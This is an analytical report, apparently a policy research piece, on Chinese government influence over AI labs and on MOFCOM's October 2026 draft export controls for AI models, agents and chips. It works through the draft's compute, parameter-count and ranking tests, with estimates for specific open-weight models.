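The inquiry doesn't seem to have slowed open releases. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the inquiry became public and published the weights in early November. DeepSeek completed its registration for open releases and overseas licensing in October. Officials were evidently willing to let a lab release its models openly while they investigated it for leaking data.

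### Pressure to use Huawei chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's for inference (running the finished model for customers). According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, these problems were the main reason the new model missed its planned May launch.

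If this report is right, officials influenced one of the most important engineering decisions a lab makes, and their advice delayed DeepSeek by months. But DeepSeek was able to reverse the decision when it didn't work, and the newspaper reported no punishment, so the pressure looks more like strong encouragement than an order.

Officials have been firmer about what companies may buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of them told their suppliers to stop work. In November Reuters reported that the government was requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips.

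Telling a private company not to buy a particular chip restricts its research more than a rule about state-funded buildings does. Still, each measure seems intended to build up a domestic chip industry and reduce dependence on an American supplier. Officials with that aim would want all the labs to buy from Huawei, but would have no need to move one lab's chips to another, as the government does in AI 2027.

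In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek might have done this without official pressure, because American export controls make the supply of Nvidia chips unreliable and give Chinese labs good reason to make their models work on other chips. The failed training run in 2025 is better evidence of official influence, because a lab choosing freely would probably have stayed with chips it knew would work.

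### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

In July 2026 Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This was most likely the company's own decision. The CAC's rule on public AI services doesn't cover tools that a company gives its own programmers. The CAC inquiry can't have caused the ban, because Anthropic didn't publish the allegations behind that inquiry until September.

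Alibaba had enough reasons of its own to ban Claude Code, though an official may have suggested the ban. A programmer who uses Claude Code sends the company's source code to an American competitor, and Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese-controlled companies to use its service. Alibaba also sells coding models that its staff could use instead. Samsung banned ChatGPT for similar reasons in 2023, after employees pasted confidential code into it.

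Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba were still harvesting Claude's answers between May and July, and that Alibaba had used the model to help build its own AI infrastructure, so the ban doesn't mean the company had stopped using Claude.

### What other countries do, and what China plans

An inquiry like the one into DeepSeek and Moonshot could happen in most countries with a privacy law. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek within 72 hours in early 2025, and authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, according to an article by law professor Théodore Christakis for the privacy association IAPP. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) calls this wave of scrutiny unprecedented.

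South Korea offers the closest comparison, because its regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to another company without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* records a voluntary suspension and corrective measures, a milder outcome than Italy's. The CAC's reported steps so far, a summons and interviews, are no harsher than what these regulators did.

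The filing system is more unusual. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed an official's approval of a chatbot's political answers before launching it. The European Union has extensive rules for AI companies, but it doesn't require this. The requirement is a heavy form of state control over speech, but it is older than the recent signs of closure and can't explain them.

China may soon regulate more of the development process. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The statement doesn't bind any lab yet, and officials have moved slowly before. The State Council put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025.

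A new law wouldn't necessarily bring the labs under state control. In April a Wuhan University report, *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), recommended borrowing ideas such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. "Whole life cycle" could mean just more paperwork at each stage, or that officials test a flagship model before its release, when they could still keep it from leaving the country. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, so safety testing alone wouldn't make China unusual, but a power to block the release of weights would matter much more for openness.

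There is little evidence that any ministry or security service takes part in a lab's daily work. The pressure over chips comes closest, because it affected how DeepSeek trained a model. The CAC staff who visited in September were investigating a particular leak, and DeepSeek's hold on employees' passports seems to have been the company's own measure. Private companies with at least three Party members are also supposed to have a Party branch, which gives officials another way to get involved, but this requirement is decades old and little is known about how such branches operate at AI labs. The security services could become more involved if the government adopts the proposal to treat theft of AI technology as a national security offence, because they would then have a legal reason to question a lab's staff whenever they suspected a leak.

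## From talks with companies to draft export rules

The proposal to make leaks of AI technology a national security offence came up in talks between officials and AI companies in June and early July 2026. MOFCOM led the talks, the NDRC sent officials, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. In October MOFCOM published draft export rules. The draft is milder than the talks had suggested on access to the models, which worried foreign users most. Foreigners could keep using China's best models through an API or an app, while the government would control transfers of the technology behind them.

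### What officials discussed with the companies

All three of Reuters' sources said the participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including models the companies had not yet released. Two said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones. Only one mentioned the security offence, and only that person said officials had brought up new limits on who may fund AI start-ups.

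A second newsroom reported on the consultations later in July. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, MOFCOM was consulting AI and chip companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs. Companies warned regulators that controls could slow innovation and adoption abroad.

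After the draft was published, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote in an explainer that officials had begun preparing it in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies along the way. On that timeline, drafting was under way before Reuters published its story on 7 July.

| Idea reported in July | Who reported it | In the October announcement |
|---|---|---|
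| Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models | three Reuters sources | partly: transfers of technology, but not use through an API or app |
| Coverage of open as well as closed models | two Reuters sources | yes, with automatic licences for open releases |
| Leaks or theft as a national security offence | one Reuters source | no |
| New limits on who may fund AI start-ups | the same source | no, though exporters must register a foreign takeover of listed technology |
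| Controls on chip designs | Financial Times | yes |
| Controls on training data | Financial Times | indirectly, through models trained on sensitive data |

The announcement omits the two ideas that come from a single source, a new criminal offence and an investment rule. The source may still be right, because neither belongs in an export catalogue and either could appear elsewhere.

### Where the three-tier plan came from

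The July coverage also described a three-tier plan. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. If officials had proposed this, it would be the strongest evidence so far that the government meant to end open releases of frontier models.

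But the plan came from a May 2026 roundtable of Chinese legal experts on how to regulate open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Reuters did not attribute the plan to officials or to anyone at the talks, and offered it only as a hint of how restrictions might work. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* rightly labels it an unofficial proposal, but then lists the tiers among the options under discussion.

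The plan carries some weight because it appeared in a court journal, which would be unlikely to print a summary that the authorities found embarrassing. But courts don't write export rules, and a journal can report a discussion without endorsing it. The October draft also sorts technologies into tiers, but it mostly leaves out the harshest idea from the roundtable. Under the draft, a lab could openly release even a very large frontier model with an automatic licence, unless the model fell under one of the prohibited items.

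### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Ten days after the Reuters story, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference with the call for "open source and openness" that some listeners took as a promise. He also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster cites Matt Sheehan's observation that "control" here covers more than keeping an AI system from going rogue.

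MOFCOM kept working on the controls after Xi's speech. On 22 July, five days later, TechRepublic still described tighter controls as under consideration, and the draft followed in October. But the ministries didn't ignore the speech. Their spokesperson listed "encouraging open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" as one of two main considerations behind the AI controls, repeating Xi's July wording almost exactly.

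Lab leaders at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This is compatible with the Reuters story. A company can discuss export rules with MOFCOM without anyone telling it to stop publishing weights, and an executive who had felt pressure would be unlikely to complain about the government to foreign visitors. Asia Society thought the consensus in favour of open weights might be less durable than the labs believed.

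At the conference, Xi also presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body headquartered in Shanghai. It has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The October draft would give its members special treatment.

### A draft and a binding duty in one announcement

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (2026) on 16 October. It combines two instruments that press reports often treat as one.

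One is a proposal to add 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The first annex to the announcement defines the technologies. The proposal is not binding until the ministries adopt a final version.

The other is pre-export registration, which has bound exporters since the day of publication and will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone who exports a technology listed in the annex must first enter the transaction in MOFCOM's online system. The duty arises in four situations:

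- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- the exporter licenses someone abroad to use technology held in China;
- a foreign party becomes the owner, or the actual controller, of technology held in China;
- MOFCOM asks for registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

Exporters have to identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. They judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The requirement also covers transfers that began before 16 October but were not complete by then.

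Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. Read literally, the announcement would let a company register the sale of a technology that the draft will prohibit, and then complete the sale, because the prohibition isn't yet law. Few companies would try this, because they would be telling MOFCOM about the deal in advance, and officials have other ways to stop it, including the security review they used against Meta's purchase of Manus.

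The ministry says it wants to gauge the demand for exporting these technologies and to guard against risks. Registration is probably also meant to show officials which companies are rushing to export before the restrictions take effect, since publishing the list in advance gives them a reason to hurry.

Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* dates the first AI items in China's export catalogue to 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance. That day, MOFCOM restricted exports of AI interfaces and of technology that recommends content based on users' data, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. When the paper was written, China restricted exports of some AI technologies but prohibited none, so the prohibited items in the new draft would be a change.

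China can also control AI exports without the catalogue. *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes a separate system under the Export Control Law for items with both civilian and military uses. The lawyers had already noticed in April that officials were looking more closely at core AI technology, and not only at changes of ownership.

### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

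Nanfengchuang magazine's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) is the best detailed account of the annex in the Chinese press. The table combines this account with MOFCOM's examples and Token Runner's translations of the item descriptions.

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; core technology of models that pass any one of three tests |
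| Agents | high-performance agents specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | agents above set performance levels |
| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | none | design of advanced AI processors, flash memory and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | none | connection, scheduling and fault-tolerance technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

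"Core data" and "important data" are terms from China's 2021 Data Security Law. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader, lower tier that regulators define sector by sector. Yuyuan Tantian explains that even a small model would fall under the controls if its makers trained it on such data.

That makes the prohibition narrower than some descriptions of it suggest. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told Global Times that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). In the draft, however, "core" and "important" describe the training data. Even the most capable model in China would not be prohibited under this item unless it had been trained on core data.

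The thresholds for agents are surprisingly precise. An agent technology is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps;
- it can run at least 60 agents together, with at least 85% agreement between them, in no more than twice the time a single agent needs;
- it can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeding at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

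The draft rules would restrict agents that make rapid decisions in changing environments only if they meet all of a separate set of conditions. They must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of humans at standard competitive games. Nanfengchuang links this item to military technology but says it could also cover the decision systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play video games.

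The figures depend heavily on how they are measured. An agent's success rate on 20-step tasks, for example, can vary widely with the tasks. Because exporters classify their own technology, a company could use an easy test to advertise its agent and a hard one to show MOFCOM that the agent falls below the threshold.

For chips, Nanfengchuang mentions manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, floating-point capability and advanced packaging, and calls the threshold fairly low. The draft covers designs and know-how, so Chinese companies could still sell finished chips abroad.

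### The three tests for a frontier model

The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model passes any one of three tests:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is among the top ten in the world.

The Biden administration had already used the first figure, 10^26 operations, in its 2023 executive order to decide which models developers had to report, and again in its January 2025 export rule on AI chips and model weights. The export rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, did not restrict openly published weights. China's draft would require a licence for open releases as well, though an automatic one.

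For Chinese models, the parameter test will often matter before the computing test. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in the training data. The largest Chinese models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network at a time. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, it reaches 10^26 FLOP only after about 170 trillion tokens:

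10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The same model could easily have 2 trillion parameters in total, and observers have read the draft's figure as a total parameter count. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) counted Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max among the models above that figure, though the ministries named no models.

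The top-ten test is the strangest of the three because it depends on how other companies' models perform. The annex's note, as quoted by Token Runner, defines the test as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A Chinese model in the top ten would be restricted even if it were harmless. A model below the other two thresholds could leave the restricted category within months because newer models had overtaken it, so a company could avoid the licence by waiting.

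There is also no single list of mainstream evaluations. A model can be seventh in coding and fifteenth in general knowledge, and companies tend to publicise the rankings where their models place highest. MOFCOM may have to name the rankings it accepts before anyone can apply this test with confidence.

The other two thresholds will cover more models as companies build bigger ones. MOFCOM's spokesperson promised to adjust the list over time and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. If the ministry is slow to update the list, a rule meant for frontier models could come to cover many ordinary ones.

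### Why the route abroad matters

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Two foreign customers could therefore face different rules for the same model, depending on how they get it.

| How a restricted model or its technology reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Already public through open source or academic papers | outside the controls |
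| Use through an API, website, app or online software service | outside the controls for models |
| Lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | outside the controls for models |
| New open-source release | automatic licence |
| Hosting on the company's own cloud abroad | within the controls; automatic licence possible |
| Local deployment on other servers abroad | within the controls; ordinary licence |

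An API customer never receives the weights. If the model is installed on a foreign bank's own computers, the bank or someone who breaks into its network could copy them. A company's own overseas cloud falls between these cases, because the weights leave China but stay in the company's possession. The ministry describes the risk there as relatively controllable.

For open source, the ministries exempt only technology that is already public. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that past open releases are outside the controls and that future ones can have automatic licences. Kimi K3's weights are exempt because Moonshot published them in July, but a larger successor would need a licence on the day of its release.

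The difference between an automatic licence and an exemption depends on how the ministry runs the licensing. The spokesperson said that exporters could "basically" export as soon as they file. If so, a lab would be delayed by perhaps an afternoon. The ordinary procedure for restricted technology is much slower. Before negotiating the substance of a deal, an exporter needs a letter of intent, which MOFCOM has 30 working days to grant or refuse. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. An open release has no buyer or contract, so it would fit this procedure badly.

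Even an automatic licence gives officials notice before a model's weights are public, which they lacked when DeepSeek released R1. It also gives them a legal way to stop a release, since they could withdraw the simplified treatment for one company or one type of model without writing a new law. The draft therefore supports Thorbecke's point in The Straits Times that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow, even though the rules favour openness.

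The spokesperson said other activities would get automatic licences, including building and running a company's own data centre abroad, having chips made at foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Chinese companies need several of these to get around American chip controls, which probably helps explain why the ministries made them easy to license.

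### What the ministries want to prevent

The official case for the AI controls is mostly about misuse. The spokesperson warned that AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself could attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger everyone if terrorists or other non-state groups obtained it. The controls are meant to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the translation Chan quotes. The spokesperson also said that all major economies control exports in these fields.

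This explains the cyber items well but the chip and cluster items badly, since a design for flash memory can't escape human control. Those items make more sense as protection for technology in which China wants to keep or gain a lead. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, put this more openly in Global Times, describing the catalogue as a way to protect the country's economic and technological interests and to stop others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technologies.

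Yuyuan Tantian was also franker than the ministry. It wrote of "targeted interception", meaning that regulators should be able to find and stop transfers that endanger national security, including those that companies disguise as ordinary business cooperation. It hoped that other countries would adopt Chinese standards, giving China more influence over international rules. These are common aims of export controls, and a government could pursue them without believing that AI could escape human control.

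According to the same explainer, Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China applies transparent technical standards without discrimination. But the ministries also promise "more convenience and support" for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. China would therefore also favor some countries over others, though more gently than the US.

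### The influence of Mythos

Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity professionals, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about this ability and worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed to develop its own Mythos. By October Chinese companies were trying to do so, according to another Reuters story, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

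In June the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and from using Fable, Anthropic's leading model for the general public. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes the July talks as mirroring these American controls. The timing makes that plausible, since the talks began around the time of the order. But the legal experts' roundtable took place in May, so some people in China were already discussing whether to keep frontier models at home. The October draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models, whereas the American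 order tried to stop them from using American ones.

Mythos could give Chinese officials a reason to want stronger cyber models for defence, and a reason to restrict their open release. A joint American and British assessment, cited by Webster, rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capability, which may be why officials have tolerated open releases so far. But Chinese labs might soon be able to release a model as capable as Mythos, and attackers could download its weights and use it against China too.

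It is unclear how the draft would treat such a model. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding vulnerabilities, but a strong general-purpose model can be used for both. Its maker could not publish it if officials counted it as malicious-code technology, but would get an automatic licence if they counted it only as a large model. The spokesperson did not settle this question in the interview, and it could be the most important one in the draft.

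### Lawyers, analysts and the companies

Two lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the Beijing firm Dacheng, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept revising some of the AI items as the industry developed. They said the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns, and that companies now wanted clearer guidance on how to comply. Their praise is weak evidence, because both had helped with the process and were speaking to a state-affiliated outlet. Their comment about guidance is more informative, because they were conceding that the thresholds, though they look precise, leave companies unsure what to do.

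The long list of exemptions supports the lawyers' account of the bargaining. A ministry working alone would have had little reason to think of lightweight models on users' devices or chip production at foreign factories. These look like cases that companies raised. If so, their warnings in July had some effect, and the government was willing to give up some control to protect the companies' business abroad.

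Nanfengchuang took a more hawkish view, saying AI governance had entered a new stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. It connected the catalogue to the Manus case and to a State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July. The magazine said the regulation controls how companies move their staff and shares abroad, while the catalogue determines which technologies count as national assets. It also called the controls a bargaining chip in international talks on AI.

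The timing gives some support to that last suggestion. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. If China had its own controls, it could offer to relax them in return for American concessions. But officials had started drafting the rules months before the dialogue began, so the dialogue can't have been the original reason for them.

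Outside China, the main reaction was worry that the supply of free models might end. Yuyuan Tantian's explainer was partly a response to this worry, since it opened with a rumour among investors and foreign policy researchers that China was about to end AI exports. Its main evidence against the rumour was that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered their open releases.

### After the comment period

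The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for a final catalogue. On 28 October, Token Runner found no amended draft or final version on the ministry's pages.

Earlier revisions took between six months and a year. The ministries opened the previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*), and the final version came out on 15 July (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). They published a draft of the revision before that in December 2022 and adopted it a year later. The AI items would become final in late April 2027 if this revision takes as long as the 2025 one, or in October 2027 if it takes a year.

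The 2025 revision also suggests that most of the new items will take effect, since its proposed controls on battery materials and gallium extraction became binding. The AI thresholds may still change, because models have been growing quickly and companies asked for adjustments throughout the drafting. A higher parameter limit would exempt some models from the licence requirement. Dropping automatic licences for open releases would do far more to close Chinese AI than any change to the thresholds.

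## How the draft rules apply to a new open-weight model

Of the draft's three tests, the computing test is the least likely to apply to a Chinese open-weight model. By a rough estimate, even the largest models of summer 2026 used only about a quarter of the 10^26 operations that would trigger it. But several have more than 2 trillion parameters, which is enough to meet the size test, and a smaller model is also covered if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. The next flagship from Moonshot or DeepSeek would therefore probably need a licence, though the ministries promise to grant one automatically for an open release.

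The press reported the same two tests. 财新网 summarized the AI controls as a limit on models above 2 trillion parameters, and DIGITIMES mentioned the ranking test in its headline, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

### The computing test

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

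DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size.

The 2026 models are much larger. The "A95B" in the full name of Qwen3.8-Max's open version means that it has 95 billion active parameters. Alibaba released it without a technical report, so outsiders have to guess how many tokens it was trained on. The 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025 are a reasonable starting point. The table also applies that number to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and assumes both activate about one in 25 of their parameters, as Qwen3.8-Max does. Only the V3 row uses a complete set of published figures.

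| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 450 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 64 billion (assumed) | 36 trillion (assumed) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 260 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 175 trillion |
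| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 112 billion (assumed) | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 150 trillion |

The assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the answer. If Kimi K3 had 200 billion active parameters and Moonshot had trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × 10^25, still well short of the threshold.

The formula's biggest omission is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This added little to V3's total, since DeepSeek used only about 5,000 of the model's 2.8 million GPU-hours for everything after the initial training. Reasoning models need far more. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, so on the estimate above, Kimi K3 would have had to generate and learn from roughly 85 trillion tokens to make up the difference.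 That is more than twice its assumed training data, which is possible but would be a strange use of scarce chips.

The formula also ignores failed runs, small experiments, the extra computing needed to process long texts, and the computing that other models use to write training data. Officials would have to decide which of these count. They would also have to decide whether a new version made by training an old model further should include the old model's computing in its total. A company that wants to avoid the licence would count only the last run, and nobody could detect this from the weights, because a weights file doesn't record how much computing went into it.

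Parameters are much easier to check, since anyone with the file can count them.

### Size and rank

The next table applies all three tests to the main models of 2026. Some entries are judgements, because the ministries have not named any models.

| Model | Weights public? | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | yes | probably not | yes | likely at launch |
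| Kimi K3.1 Pro | yes | unclear | yes | likely |
| Qwen3.8-Max | yes, text-only version | probably not | yes | likely at launch |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | yes | probably not | no | yes, by one account |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | yes | no | no | possible |
| Qwen4-Max | no | unclear | yes | possible |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | no | unclear | yes | unclear |

The entry for K3.1 Pro relies on People's Daily, which called it the largest open model in the world, so it should have at least K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. The figure for ERNIE 5.0 comes from Nanfengchuang, which also points out that Baidu never published the model and so can't use the exemption for technology already in the public domain. Baidu could still sell access through an API, but it would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's servers.

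The size test alone would cover Moonshot and Alibaba, but not DeepSeek. V4-Pro is 400 billion parameters below the threshold, and V4.1-Flash has barely a quarter of the parameters needed to reach it. A lab could plausibly design around this test, because it can reduce a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters while keeping most of those active on each token. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters might be nearly as good as one with 2.1 trillion. But if the smaller model still ranked in the top ten, the rules would cover it anyway.

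The DeepSeek cases therefore depend on the ranking test, which is poorly suited to deciding them. Nanfengchuang puts V4-Pro in the global top ten without naming the ranking it used. Yuyuan Tantian lists the top ten among the clear numerical standards that are supposed to spare companies from guessing what regulators want, but companies would still have to guess a lot.

Applying the draft rules would first require deciding whether to count models or developers. American companies sell several versions of each model, and these could fill the first ten places on a leaderboard that lists every version separately. If the leaderboard listed only each developer's best model, most of the big Chinese labs would probably be in the top ten. The choice of benchmark matters as much, since Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro each beat the other on some coding tests.

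Timing is also a problem, because the draft rules depend on a model's rank at the time of export, and independent testers can't rank a model before they have access to it. Moonshot launched K3's service on 16 July, according to CSET, and published the weights on 27 July, so testers had eleven days. DeepSeek usually publishes weights on launch day, so it would have to predict its own ranking, and an official could later disagree.

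If MOFCOM does not specify the ranking, it can treat the same model as covered or uncovered and defend either decision. A careful company would then file whenever it was in doubt, since filing takes little effort and an unlicensed export could bring heavy penalties. As a result, MOFCOM would see more releases than the thresholds alone would cover.

### From filing to download

Suppose a lab has finished a 3-trillion-parameter model, trained on ordinary web text and code, and wants to publish the weights under the MIT licence. For now, the only requirement on the lab is pre-export registration. The lab decides for itself that the model is on the draft list and enters the release in MOFCOM's online system.

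The form suits a sale better than a free download. Under Announcement No. 48, exporters report a recipient, a destination and a price, but anyone anywhere can download an open model for free. Exporters may combine several technologies in one entry if they are going to the same recipient, and otherwise should generally file separately. It is unclear how this rule would work when the recipient is the public. The announcement's summary of the form doesn't mention the weights or any safety test results, so officials would learn that a model is coming but not necessarily what it can do.

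The announcement also sets no waiting period and no approval step, so in principle the lab can register and publish on the same day. But the ministry's spokesperson invited companies with difficulties to consult the two ministries, and an official could use such a conversation to suggest waiting. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the resulting delay from an engineering delay.

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the lab will need an automatic licence as well. The promise that exporters can "basically" export as soon as they file leaves officials some discretion. An official uneasy about a release could ask whether the training data included anything classed as important, or whether the model is so good at finding software flaws that it belongs under a different item. Each question would take time to answer. An agent framework published with the weights could raise a further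 question because, according to Nanfengchuang, the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could cross the separate thresholds for agents.

The draft does not require a government test before each model release, though officials might eventually want one. Yuyuan Tantian argues that safety testing needs far less computing power than training, so more research institutes and even government departments can now do it. The account uses this argument to support openness, since published weights let researchers worldwide look for problems, but it would support government testing before release equally well.

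After the lab publishes, the weights count as public technology, and withdrawing the licence wouldn't remove existing copies. The rules still cover whatever the lab kept back, including its unpublished training code and any better version of the model. Alibaba's paid Qwen3.8-Max, for example, can do more than the published version. If a foreign bank wanted to run the paid version on its own servers, Alibaba could not rely on having published the weaker one, and it would probably need an ordinary licence under the final catalogue.

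### A model in the prohibited tier

Suppose the same lab trains a second, much smaller model for the operator of China's power grid, using records that the state classes as core data. Regardless of the size and ranking tests, the draft would bar the lab from exporting this model, either as a free download or to a paying customer.

The lab might not even be able to offer the grid model to foreigners through an API. The spokesperson said that API and app access fall outside the controls, but was talking about restricted models and didn't mention prohibited ones. Few companies would want to sell such a model abroad anyway, so the omission may never matter.

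A general-purpose flagship model is unlikely to fall into the prohibited tier unless its makers are careless. A lab that mixed a customer's core data into its main training set could lose the right to publish its best model, and removing the data's influence after training would be difficult. Labs that work for state customers therefore have a strong reason to keep those projects separate from their main models, and DeepSeek's new checks on its training data could help with that.

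### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and completed open release and overseas licensing. This was the first public sign of how the new duty worked in practice.

English-language reports made the registration sound like a bigger decision. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translated the post as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and *China won't stop its AI from going global* called the registration an approval. The Chinese text reports a completed registration and doesn't mention an approval, which would imply that officials had looked at particular models and judged them safe to release.

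MiniMax confirmed the part of the story about itself the next evening. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, some recently released and some forthcoming. 南财智讯's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026) describes the announcement as voluntary. MiniMax presumably wanted to reassure its shareholders. The filing is better evidence than the original post because a listed company can face serious penalties for misleading shareholders.

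The filing also shows that a company can register a model before releasing it and can handle several registrations at about the same time. If MOFCOM lets labs register a season's models together, the paperwork need not delay any single launch.

There is no similar document from DeepSeek, which isn't a publicly listed company. Stan reported that neither company immediately answered Reuters, and The Next Web had not verified the post. DeepSeek probably did register, because Yuyuan Tantian was right about MiniMax and it would be odd for an account close to the state broadcaster to invent a registration that MOFCOM could check in its own system. Neither the post nor the filing names the models, so it isn't clear which of the draft's tests the companies thought they met, and they may have registered just to be safe.

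### What the labs have released since 16 October

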